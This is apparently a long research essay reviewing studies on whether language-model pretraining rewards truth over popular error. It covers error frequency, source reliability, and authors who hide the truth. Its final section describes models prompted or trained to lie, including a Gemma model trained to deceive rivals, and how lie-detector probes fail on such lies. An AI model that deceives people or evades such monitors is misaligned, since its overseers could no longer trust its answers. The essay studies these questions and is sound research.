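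Krestnikov also trained models on related text that contained no errors. The smallest model still put about a third of the measured probability on wrong solutions it had never seen, while the largest put only 0.3 percent there. The smaller models' low shares in the random-error condition therefore don't show a bias toward errors.

An ideal predictor of this training text would have a share of 50 percent in both conditions, so the loss doesn't reward the extra nine points. They may arise because a limited network learns correct methods more easily than random mistakes. Some of them could also come from the measure, which ignores wrong solutions that aren't on the list. A model that gave 50 percent of its probability to the correct solution, 35 percent to the listed errors and 15 percent to other strings would have a share of 59 percent without favoring the truth.

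The difference between the conditions was larger when the models wrote solutions themselves under greedy decoding. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 percent of new problems, compared with 35.5 percent for models trained with one false rule. A vote would produce this kind of difference, because random errors split the false half of the probability among many answers.

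### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the study explained the results through compression. It argued that a model has to store whatever it learns, so the more information a false system takes to describe, the more the model should favor the truth. Two experiments seemed to support this.

One experiment increased the number of false rules for each type of problem. Going from one rule to two raised the correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons from 47 to 79 percent, but its share hardly changed, going from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The other experiment used a single false rule that depended on a table of constants, and lengthened the table. The correct solution did better against the one wrong answer in the training text, but not against the full list. In both, the apparent gain came from models spreading their probability over several wrong answers.

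Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that something other than length makes consistent errors do worse than chance, and that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

Even a consistent error can have a smaller share than the correct solution. The simplest rule in the table experiment was a single consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem and left the other steps correct. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a 55.6 percent share against it. This result is still unexplained.

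### Errors that follow a pattern

People who forget to carry a digit get a different wrong answer to each sum, but they make the same mistake every time. A predictor that learns the mistake can predict the wrong answer to a new sum. Krestnikov tested errors of roughly this kind on larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each false answer was the correct product plus a number from a table of ten, chosen by the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem.

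With this learnable pattern, the correct solution's share on new problems was 43 to 45 percent at all five model sizes, compared with 54 to 57 percent when the errors were random and about 50 percent with one false rule. When the table entry depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47 to 50 percent.

At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had 65 percent of the probability when compared only with the specific false answer in the training text, so the low share doesn't mean that the models preferred that false answer. The learnable pattern may have drawn the models towards false answers in general, or just made them less sure of the correct one, and Krestnikov can't tell which. The problems also differed between conditions.

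All these models are small by current standards, and the larger ones processed less than half of their training text. The clearest results come from artificial mathematics, but Krestnikov also ran a test on Wikipedia, replacing names consistently in half of the training paragraphs, for example turning every "France" into "Japan". The models then predicted the true version of a new paragraph better than the false one between 46 and 49 percent of the time, so they didn't filter out this consistent falsehood either.

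### How often a statement appears

A model can learn a shared error that is no more common than the truth, but it favors the error much more when the error is more common. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons. At 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent of them. Being more common helped random errors much less. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 36 percent of the probability, compared with its 20 percent share of the text.

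Frequency matters for ordinary facts too. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". The probability of a correct reply rose with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect straight line).

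For English facts, the rule that the model recalls a fact if at least 108 documents mention both its parts was correct 82 percent of the time. The model recalled about 80 percent of these facts, so guessing that it recalled all of them would have been almost as accurate. The correlation across all the languages is better evidence than the rule's accuracy.

As an exception, the model could recall some facts that seldom appear in, say, Catalan, apparently because it had learned them from English. This happened mostly with names, and more in languages that use the Latin alphabet, so similar spelling probably helped. Liu and colleagues looked only at true facts, and they counted any document that mentions both parts of a fact, even one that denies the connection. But the result gives no reason to think a model would learn a false pairing less well if people repeated it as often.

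### Popular misconceptions in older and newer models

If training rewards a model for reproducing shared errors, we might expect better predictors to repeat more of them. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They found that the better predictors of the time did repeat more of these errors. They call a false answer that is likely given the training text an "imitative falsehood".

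The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. The largest model in another family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

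The small models scored higher partly because they made fewer claims, and the test counts any answer that avoids a false claim as truthful. Lin and colleagues had also removed questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which made the test harder especially for that model. However, larger models also did worse in the GPT-Neo/J family, and they did better on ordinary trivia questions in the same style.

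Recent base models show the opposite trend. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, gave Qwen2.5 base models a choice between a true and a false answer to TruthfulQA questions. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, chose the false answer 53 percent of the time, and the largest, with 72 billion, chose it 12 percent of the time.

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared benchmark scores for 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell with size among small models and rose again among larger ones. The turning point ranged from about 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters. OLMo scored 31.1 percent at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, while the Qwen3 and Phi families showed no initial fall. Amin attributes this mainly to more careful selection of training data, but the families also differ in other ways.

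Some of the improvement may not reflect knowledge of the facts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree could get 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers two answers, but *Judging by the cover* shows that surface features such as length and negation still help identify the true one. Models may also have seen the questions and answers during training, and Canale didn't check whether they had.

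Even a real improvement wouldn't show that training has started to reward truth over belief. A question with two labeled options looks like part of a quiz, and people who write quizzes usually look up the answers. A better predictor may only have learned that quiz writers are better informed than people who casually mention mirrors.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested base models repeatedly during training. Each prompt began with correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model then judged either a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, or a common misconception. The labeled examples were equally consistent with judging claims by whether they are true and judging them by whether they sound true.

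OLMo 3 models switched back and forth between the two rules during training, and more training didn't steadily move them toward the truth. Their loss and standard benchmark scores stayed stable throughout. Ordinary text seldom looks like these prompts, so a model can change which rule it follows on them with almost no effect on its loss.

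## How tracking reliability lowers loss

A predictor can't predict exactly which mistake a stranger will make in a multiplication, but after several wrong answers it should assign a higher probability to further mistakes. Evidence about an author's reliability therefore helps predict what else that author writes.

Suppose that half the people on the puzzle forum answer yes/no questions correctly 90 percent of the time, and the other half guess. Overall, 70 percent of answers are right. Somebody answers two questions, and the predictor can work out the correct answer to both. The chance that the second answer is right rises to 76 percent if the first is right and falls to 57 percent if the first is wrong.

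One answer is weak evidence, so judging it saves only about 0.025 bits on the next. After many answers, the predictor can be almost certain whether this person guesses, and the saving approaches 0.15 bits per answer. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, the average losses are:

| What the predictor knows | Average loss per answer (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the question or the person | 1.00 |
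| Whether the person guesses | 1.00 |
| The correct answer | 0.88 |
| The correct answer and whether the person guesses | 0.73 |

Knowing the correct answer lowers a predictor's loss by 0.12 bits, or by 0.27 bits if it also knows whether the person answering guesses. Knowing whether the person guesses doesn't help a predictor that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. So the predictor needs facts to judge the person's earlier answers as well as to predict the next one.

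### One hidden bit in four tokens

The underlying assumption is that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*.

To study what next-token prediction rewards, researchers invented a simple kind of text. Each sequence has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random picks from the list of all attributes.

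Suppose the list has 1,024 attributes and half the sequences are true. Two predictors have memorized every correct pair and try to predict the last token.

- One ignores whether the first pair was correct. It gives "Tokyo" a probability of about 1/2 and divides the rest among the other attributes. Its loss is about 1 bit on true sequences and 11 bits on false ones, for an average of 6.
- The other checks the first pair. After "France Paris", it is almost certain of "Tokyo" and has a loss of about 0. After "France Rome", it gives all 1,024 attributes the same probability and has a loss of 10 bits. Its average is 5.

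Checking the first pair saves 1 bit. For N attributes, where N is large, the average losses are

without checking: ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) [log₂(1/(1 − ρ)) + log₂ N]

with checking: (1 − ρ) log₂ N

The difference is the binary entropy of ρ, ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ)). It measures how uncertain the predictor would be, without checking, about whether the sequence is true. It peaks at 1 bit when half the sequences are true, and falls to 0.47 bits when 90 percent are true and 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. With a short list of attributes, the difference is slightly smaller because a random pick is sometimes correct.

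When 99 percent of sequences are true, about four fifths of the reduction in loss comes from the false ones. They are rare, but checking lowers the loss by 6.6 bits on each of them, compared with about 0.014 bits on each true one.

In this artificial text, the "correct" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject, so the experiment can't separate fact from consensus. If most authors write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then "arthritis" counts as the correct attribute, and a doctor who writes that the habit is harmless looks unreliable. A predictor of real text would need more than one hidden bit to distinguish doctors from cranks, which would improve its predictions because the two groups both contradict popular opinion but go on to write different things.

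### How a small network detects a false statement

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a single-layer transformer can check the first pair. To predict the last token, the network adds up contributions from earlier tokens. When it sees "France", it learns to add a signal for "Paris" and subtract one for "France". It learns to do the reverse when it sees "Paris". In a sequence that begins "France Paris", these contributions largely cancel. In one that begins "France Rome", the signals for Paris, Rome, France and Italy all remain.

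The network then rescales its activations to a fixed length, a standard step called normalization. If the first pair's contributions have canceled, little remains besides the signal for "Tokyo", so rescaling strengthens that signal and makes the prediction more confident. If they haven't canceled, the signal is a smaller part of the total and the prediction is less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that normalization also creates a truth direction in this network, because no linear classifier can separate true from false sequences without it.

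The network learned in two phases when all of its parameters were trained on text that was 99 percent true. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorized the correct pairs, and it predicted a correct ending even when the first pair was wrong. True and false sequences became separable in its activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the network began to assign less probability to correct endings in false sequences. This order makes sense because a network can't recognize a wrong capital until it has learned the right one.

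The larger the share of true text, the later the second phase came. It still happened when 99.9 percent of the text was true, where checking lowers the loss on the last token by at most 0.011 bits, but not at 100 percent. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases when the researchers paired true sentences with true ones and false with false.

Llama 3 8B, which learned from ordinary text, also responds to false context. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave it sentences about which languages people speak, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations along the truth direction made the correct answer more probable again. However, few real documents consist of several false sentences, so this result doesn't show how much a model lowers its loss on ordinary text by tracking whether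 earlier statements are true.

### Whether falsehoods cluster in real documents

The reduction in loss depends on how strongly false statements cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues estimated this clustering from documents in which annotators had labeled whether each event happened. After removing the uncertain cases, they counted 2.09 percent of events as "certain false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same document would both be false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 percent, about twice as high.

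The labels don't record authors' errors, though, because Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who introduced them in *MAVEN-FACT*, had annotators judge only from the text, without outside knowledge. If an article describes a battle that never took place, the battle still counts as a fact. If an article states that a hurricane never reached land, the landfall is labeled "certain false", even though the statement may be true.

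The figures therefore show that a document that mentions one thing that didn't happen is more likely to mention another. The documents' topics could easily explain this. The documents are the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, according to *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which describes how they were collected, though Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. About a third are about military conflicts. An accurate account of a siege might mention both reinforcements that never came and a surrender that never happened.

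Labels also cluster only weakly within documents. Ravfogel and colleagues' figures imply that knowing one event's label saves only about 0.0003 bits in predicting the label of another event in the same document. If all the labels in a document matched, knowing one would save 0.15 bits.

A better test would use documents whose claims somebody has checked against the facts. A page claiming the moon landings were faked probably contains other false claims. But the many teachers who believe that we use only ten percent of our brains are presumably right about most of what they teach. If an author's reliability varies a lot by subject, one mistake is poor evidence about their next statement, unless the two are on related subjects.

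### Truthful and untruthful personas

A predictor can also learn about an author's reliability from similar authors. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models sort authors into personas, types of author inferred from context. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs. If authors who tend to be truthful share such features, a model can use the features to recognize a truthful author and predict true statements even on subjects it has never seen that author write about.

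Joshi and colleagues looked for such a persona in Alpaca, a model post-trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it to give true answers to 80 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers on the remaining questions, which were about unrelated facts, rose from 39 to 74 percent. Fine-tuning it on false answers instead reduced the rate to 10 percent. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from practice at answering questions.

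Some of the improvement may still come from practice at this particular test, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the rate only from 54 to 59 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning had a clearer effect, lowering the rate to 31 percent.

To test whether such generalization depends on the training text, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on made-up arithmetic. They gave each operator two possible meanings and called one true and the other false. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition or 1 if it meant subtraction. Each line of text contained its author's name and one equation.

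Three authors used all four operators. Four other authors used only three of them, and the researchers tested what the model predicted these authors would write with the fourth.

- In one version, two of the first three authors nearly always used the true meanings, and the third nearly always used the false ones. The model then expected an author who had been right with three operators to be right with the fourth, and one who had been wrong with three to be wrong again.
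- In the other version, each of the first three authors was right with only two operators, and they were mostly right with different ones. The model's expectations were then erratic. It even expected the author with the best record to be wrong with the fourth operator, apparently because the most similar author was.

Both versions included the true meaning of every operator. But the second version had no group of authors who were right about everything, so the model would not have predicted the text better by connecting being right about one operator with being right about another.

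Using the first version, Joshi and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations just before it gave an answer. Whichever author the line named, the probes recovered the true answer with at least 92 percent accuracy and the false answer with at least 79 percent. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation stayed below 50 percent. The network seems to compute both answers and then select one according to the author, so predicting a mistaken author may not hide the true answer. This may hold only for errors that follow a consistent rule, as these did.

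The researchers also chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true, so, as with Andreas's encyclopedia, training can't reward the model for learning which group is right. Joshi and colleagues don't know which features distinguish truthful authors in real text, and acknowledge that a model might rely on superficial ones.

### Learning more from useful sources

Reliability might also affect how much a model learns from a document. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that knowing what a Wikipedia article contains probably helps predict more text than knowing what a post on the forum 4chan contains. A model that learned to recognize useful sources could absorb more from them.

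They tested this by fine-tuning Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, they trained the model on statements that a made-up name stood for a famous person, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which named its source. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers always fitted the statements from one source and never those from the other. For example, they might describe "xyz" as a queen, which fits Cleopatra, but place "abc" in the United Kingdom when the unreliable source had identified "abc" as Socrates.

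In the second stage, the model saw only new statements about new names from the same two sources. The researchers then asked it about those names. Its answers matched the statements more often when the statements came from the source that had been useful before. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with different names and strings. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models.

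In the first stage, absorbing statements from the useful source lowers the loss on the questions. The second stage contains no questions, so nothing in it rewards absorbing more from one source than from the other. The training loss on the statements was almost the same for both sources. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the result as the model inferring from earlier training data which source is reliable, and cites a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues as a second demonstration.

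"Reliable" here means consistent with other text in the training data. A source that repeated popular misconceptions would count as reliable if enough other documents repeated them. The model could also give a source's record more weight than the evidence about a particular claim. In an experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the useful source was right for 95 percent of names and the other source was wrong for 95 percent. The model absorbed the useful source's occasional false statements more than the other source's occasional true ones.

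It isn't clear how this works. When the model answered a question about a name, probes of its activations couldn't identify which source had introduced that name, so the model probably doesn't use information about the source while answering. The first stage of training may instead make the adjustments from a useful source's statements more similar to those from the matching questions, so that learning a new statement also improves the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find that the adjustments were more similar for useful sources, but they don't know why.

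Another result doesn't fit the explanation that the model simply learned which source to trust. When asked directly whom a new name stood for, the model did better on names from a third source it had never seen before than on names from the useful one. This didn't happen when the researchers combined the two stages. They used only artificial data, so whether models learn to favor Wikipedia over 4chan this way during ordinary training remains untested.

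### Credibility against repetition

If training teaches models to track reliability, we might expect them to give more weight to credible sources when they read conflicting claims. Several recent tests gave post-trained models prompts containing such claims. Post-training may encourage a model to accept whatever a user provides, so the results are only indirect evidence about next-token prediction.

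In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, place or thing. The tables differed in one detail and came from different invented sources. Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Because the subjects and sources were fictional, the models can't have learned the answers or those sources' track records in training.

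When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models reversed this preference and favored it over the government's, with their probabilities shifting by about 30 percentage points on average. Attributing a single table to two different users shifted them by only 6 points, so the repeated text evidently mattered much more than the number of people who supported the claim. Next-token prediction may encourage this, since words that have already appeared in a document are often likely to appear again.

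The reliability of real news sites had even less influence in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a news site had given a number, which was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three, and asked again. The size of the change in the models' answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity (0 means no relationship).

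Larger and newer models were better at moving towards correct numbers and resisting wrong ones, but no better at taking account of the source. They seem to have checked the claims against what they had already learned about the subject. This also uses facts to assess a text, but it doesn't help when the model has learned nothing relevant to the claim.

The models did have some information about the sites' reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site's reliability before answering again, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with a composite of established ratings. The changes in the models' answers then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so the models used this information much more when prompted to rate the sites first.

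In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap. Every model they tested could identify the better sources when asked. They then gave the models a made-up document from a dubious source, such as a piece of fan fiction, along with irrelevant pages, told them to ignore untrustworthy sources, and asked a question that only the dubious document answered. Every model still repeated the document's claim more than 35 percent of the time, and most did so nearly always.

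The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the dubious one. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did best. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models recognize differences in quality but have trouble not copying the text they are given.

Even an explicit statement about reliability may not prevent this. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after a hint from a source, and the prompt stated how accurate the source was. A hint carries no information if the source is 25 percent accurate, which is chance level, and it rules out the suggested answer if the source is 0 percent accurate. In both cases, the hint made the models substantially more likely to choose the suggested answer.

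## Text whose author hides the truth

Someone who answers 100 multiple-choice questions and gets every one wrong probably knows most of the answers, because a guesser would get some right. A liar's text also depends on the truth, because what liars hide affects which subjects they avoid, which details they leave vague and where their story later breaks down. A predictor that has worked out what they are hiding can therefore predict their text better than one that assumes it is true. On this argument, next-token prediction rewards modeling the facts even when the text contradicts them.

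The argument works only if the author knows the truth, and many people who write falsehoods don't.

### Four authors and an empty bank account

Suppose a company claims to have 40 million euros in a foreign bank account, but the account is empty. Four of its employees write about its finances.

| Author | Believes the account holds | Writes | Avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director, who lies and knows the truth | Nothing | "We hold 40 million euros in cash" | Naming the bank, or any plan that needs the cash |
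| Treasurer, who lies but is wrong about the truth | 30 million | "We hold 40 million euros in cash" | A secret withdrawal of 10 million |
| Press officer, who sincerely repeats the lie | 40 million | "We hold 40 million euros in cash" | Nothing |
| Investor relations manager, who selects true statements | Nothing | "Sales have doubled in three years" | The subject of cash |

To predict the sentence about 40 million euros, a predictor needs to model what each author believes and wants readers to believe, but not what is in the account. If somebody secretly returned the money the night before the director wrote the annual report, the report would be the same.

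In the treasurer's case, an accurate model of the account could even make predictions worse. The treasurer thinks 30 million is left, and so might promise shareholders a dividend of 20 million. A predictor that modeled the account as empty, and the treasurer as aware of this, would give that promise too low a probability.

The press officer has nothing to hide and will gladly tell a journalist which bank to call. The 40 million figure comes from someone who knew the truth, but a predictor that has seen the director's report can copy it from there.

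The investor relations manager misleads readers without writing a single false sentence. *a criteron for deception*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, covers this case by defining a statement as deceptive if the speaker expects it to make the listener more surprised to learn the truth as the speaker understands it. (The essay measures surprise the same way the training loss does.) The definition depends on the speaker's beliefs rather than the content of the account. By this definition, the director, the treasurer and the manager all deceive their readers, and the press officer doesn't.

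### From the report to the court's findings

Next-token prediction rewards modeling the fact itself, and not only the author's beliefs about it, once the text includes evidence that the author doesn't control, such as a bank's letter to the auditors or a court's findings.

In a hypothetical legal archive, each file contains a company's annual report, followed by the findings of a court that investigated whether the reported cash existed. The court is always right. In half of the files the cash existed, and in the other half the finance director had invented it. Honest directors name the bank in 80 percent of their reports. Dishonest ones do so in only 40 percent, because anyone can call a named bank to check.

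| Predictor | Loss on whether the report names the bank (bits) | Loss on whether the court finds the money missing (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the report and the findings as unrelated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.97 |
| Uses the report as evidence about the money | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.85 |
| Knows from the start whether the money exists | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

The chance that the money is missing rises from 50 to 75 percent if the report doesn't name the bank, and falls to 33 percent if it does. Using this clue saves 0.12 bits on the court's finding. Knowing from the start whether the money is missing saves 0.12 bits on the report and another 0.88 on the finding, for a total of 1 bit, the most that a yes/no fact with even odds can save.

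Most of the saving therefore comes from predicting the court's words, not the liar's. If press officers had written all the reports, the missing bank names would provide no evidence, but knowing the fact would still save the whole bit on the finding. The judge's findings also express beliefs, but bank records that the director couldn't control shaped those beliefs.

One bit is very little compared with the total loss on a long report. But real findings include many more details, such as who forged which invoices and when. A predictor that had inferred how the fraud operated could use that inference many times.

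### How much genre explains

Much deceptive text is so formulaic that a predictor may not need to work out what the author is hiding. The phrase "never in an accident" appears in both honest and dishonest car advertisements, and a predictor can learn it without learning anything about the car. Slogans are even easier to predict because they always use the same words.

If lying barely changes how people write, detecting that an author is lying barely lowers a model's loss on that author's text. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, collected texts that test this. They asked people to write short, persuasive arguments for claims such as that camels store water in their humps, and also asked what the writers believed. Some writers believed the claim they argued for, and others thought it was false. One of the insincere writers warned readers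 against the "misconception" that the humps contain fat.

The researchers measured features that psychologists associate with lying, such as word count, pronouns and emotional language. None correlated significantly with whether the writer was lying. Language models asked to identify the liars did little better than chance. Their best F1 scores, which account for both missed lies and false alarms, were 0.53 to 0.57, while random guessing gets about 0.5. One prompt scored 0.73, but mainly because it led the model to call everything deceptive. Larger models weren't substantially better.

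Models detected lies more easily in other collections. A fine-tuned model scored nearly 0.8 on one set of opinion pieces about subjects such as euthanasia. However, the useful features differed between collections, so Velutharambath and colleagues suspect the models had learned quirks of how researchers gathered the texts.

*On lying and being lied to*, an analysis of 242 transcripts of typed conversations, found that liars wrote more and used more words for seeing and touching, the opposite of what psychological theories predict. Motivated liars also avoided causal terms, perhaps because an explanation gives the other person more to check. The other person's wording changed too, even though they didn't know which conversations contained lies. Detecting a lie could therefore help a predictor with the other person's text as well as the liar's.

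The people who argued about camels had little at stake and only had to hide an opinion. Their texts in the English collection averaged about 90 words. A fraudulent finance director has to keep invented figures consistent across years of reports, which gives a predictor many more clues. The genre objection is probably right about advertisements, slogans and most short lies, but weaker for long documents that make specific, checkable claims.

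The genre of a text can also reveal what its author is hiding. A model that identifies an email as a lottery scam can predict a request for a fee, and in that sense it has learned that there is no prize.

### Speakers and characters who are wrong

To predict what the treasurer writes, a model would have to represent the treasurer's belief separately from the fact. Psychologists use stories to test whether children can do this. In one, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket while John either watches or is out of the room. The child then has to say where John will look for the book.

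Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 such stories to 41 open-weight models, both base and post-trained, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations as the next word. Only 14 models gave probabilities that clearly reflected what the character had seen. The best were versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, including the base model, which got about 74.5 percent right. People got 82.7 percent right and the average model got 56.4 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

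*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) examines how this ability develops during next-token training. The Pythia base models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, stayed at chance regardless of size. The two larger OLMo 2 models improved, but only late in training. They generally learned to track what the character believed after they had learned to answer questions about where the object was and who had moved it.

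Even then, the result depended on the word "thinks". When John hadn't seen the move, the larger base models did better than chance on "John thinks the book is in the" but worse than chance on "John looks for the book in the". They also leaned towards the old location after "thinks" even when John had watched the move. Writers often use "thinks" when somebody is mistaken, so the word is a useful cue for prediction. Trott and colleagues found that people have a similar bias.

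These stories state the facts, and the model has to infer the belief. In a fraudulent report, the model is given the author's claim and has to infer the truth, so it isn't clear that facts would come first there too.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for separate representations of belief and fact inside two post-trained models. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. They trained probes on attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. In Mistral-7B, probes on many heads detected what the pitcher really contained. Probes on most heads could not detect what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80 percent accuracy.

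Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations in a direction associated with the character believing something false. Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 percent on stories with a mistaken character and fell from 95 to 85 percent on the others. The second model, DeepSeek-7B, also improved on stories with a mistaken character and got worse on the others. The share of stories for which it answered both versions correctly rose only from 37 to 38 percent, so the shift may have changed which answer it tended to give more than how well it tracked beliefs.

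Authors rarely state their beliefs, so a predictor also has to infer them from wording. If Paul asks "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", Paul probably thinks that Julian does. *Are explicit belief representations necessary?* (Pan and Bergen, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with a statistical model that explicitly represents speakers' beliefs. The statistical model was better at predicting people's judgments of how certain Paul was, but it had an advantage because its parameters came from human ratings in a related experiment.

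By default, models seem to expect speakers to be sincere. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested what models think a character called Robin might say about whether a skywalk is safe. When it was safe but Robin had no evidence of this and didn't believe it, no model expected her to call it safe, although that would have been true. Most models expected Robin to say what she believed, even when her evidence contradicted it. Expecting sincerity is enough to predict what the press officer says, but predicting the director takes an extra step.

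### Truth probes on deceptive answers

If a model represents the truth while it writes a lie, a probe might be able to find that representation. Most tests of this use post-trained models that researchers have told or trained to say false things, so these tests give indirect evidence about next-token prediction.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked three post-trained models questions such as whether the Earth is a globe. Each model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. After checking, the researchers had 8,916 answers, on which they tested eight published probes and a new one.

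In the first test, true answers followed the assistant's prompt and false ones followed the character's, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both kinds of answer after the character's prompt. In another test, they asked for the answers to simple sums in square brackets, and offered a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table shows some results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

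| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer in the wrong brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's replies when asked whether it had just lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
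| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The scores near zero in the last column mean most of these probes preferred a wrong sum in the right brackets. They had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually coincided with truth in their training data. The new probe's perfect score there is unsurprising, since its training data included conflicts between truth and instructions. Its success with the characters is better evidence that the models still represented the true answer.

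Another test gave the model a character with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. A probe trained on plain true and false statements, like the one Marks and Tegmark used, scored only 0.621, while several other probes were nearly perfect. This suggests that a model can represent a fact separately from a character's belief, but that a probe won't necessarily find the fact. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant had answered correctly, so the results don't cover misconceptions that the model shares.

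The probe that relies on a follow-up question comes from *Did you lie?* (2026), where it did fairly well on other kinds of deception. Its median accuracy across the models tested was 82 percent, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. It scored 0.328 on the characters, so success on one kind of lie may not carry over to another.

A model can still represent the truth when a probe for it scores below chance. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model sees a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite. With allies, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could track either. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time, such a probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds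 of conversation scored 1.000.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have helped. The number also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may simply have read a stored copy of it. A finance director's report doesn't state the true balance, so a model would have to infer it before a probe could find it.

Only one of these probe studies compared base models with their post-trained versions. Ying and colleagues tested probes for ordinary truths on answers that a model had changed to agree with a user. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. Post-training therefore seems to have made this kind of falsehood harder for these probes to detect.

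## Corrections, rebuttals and disputes that are later settled

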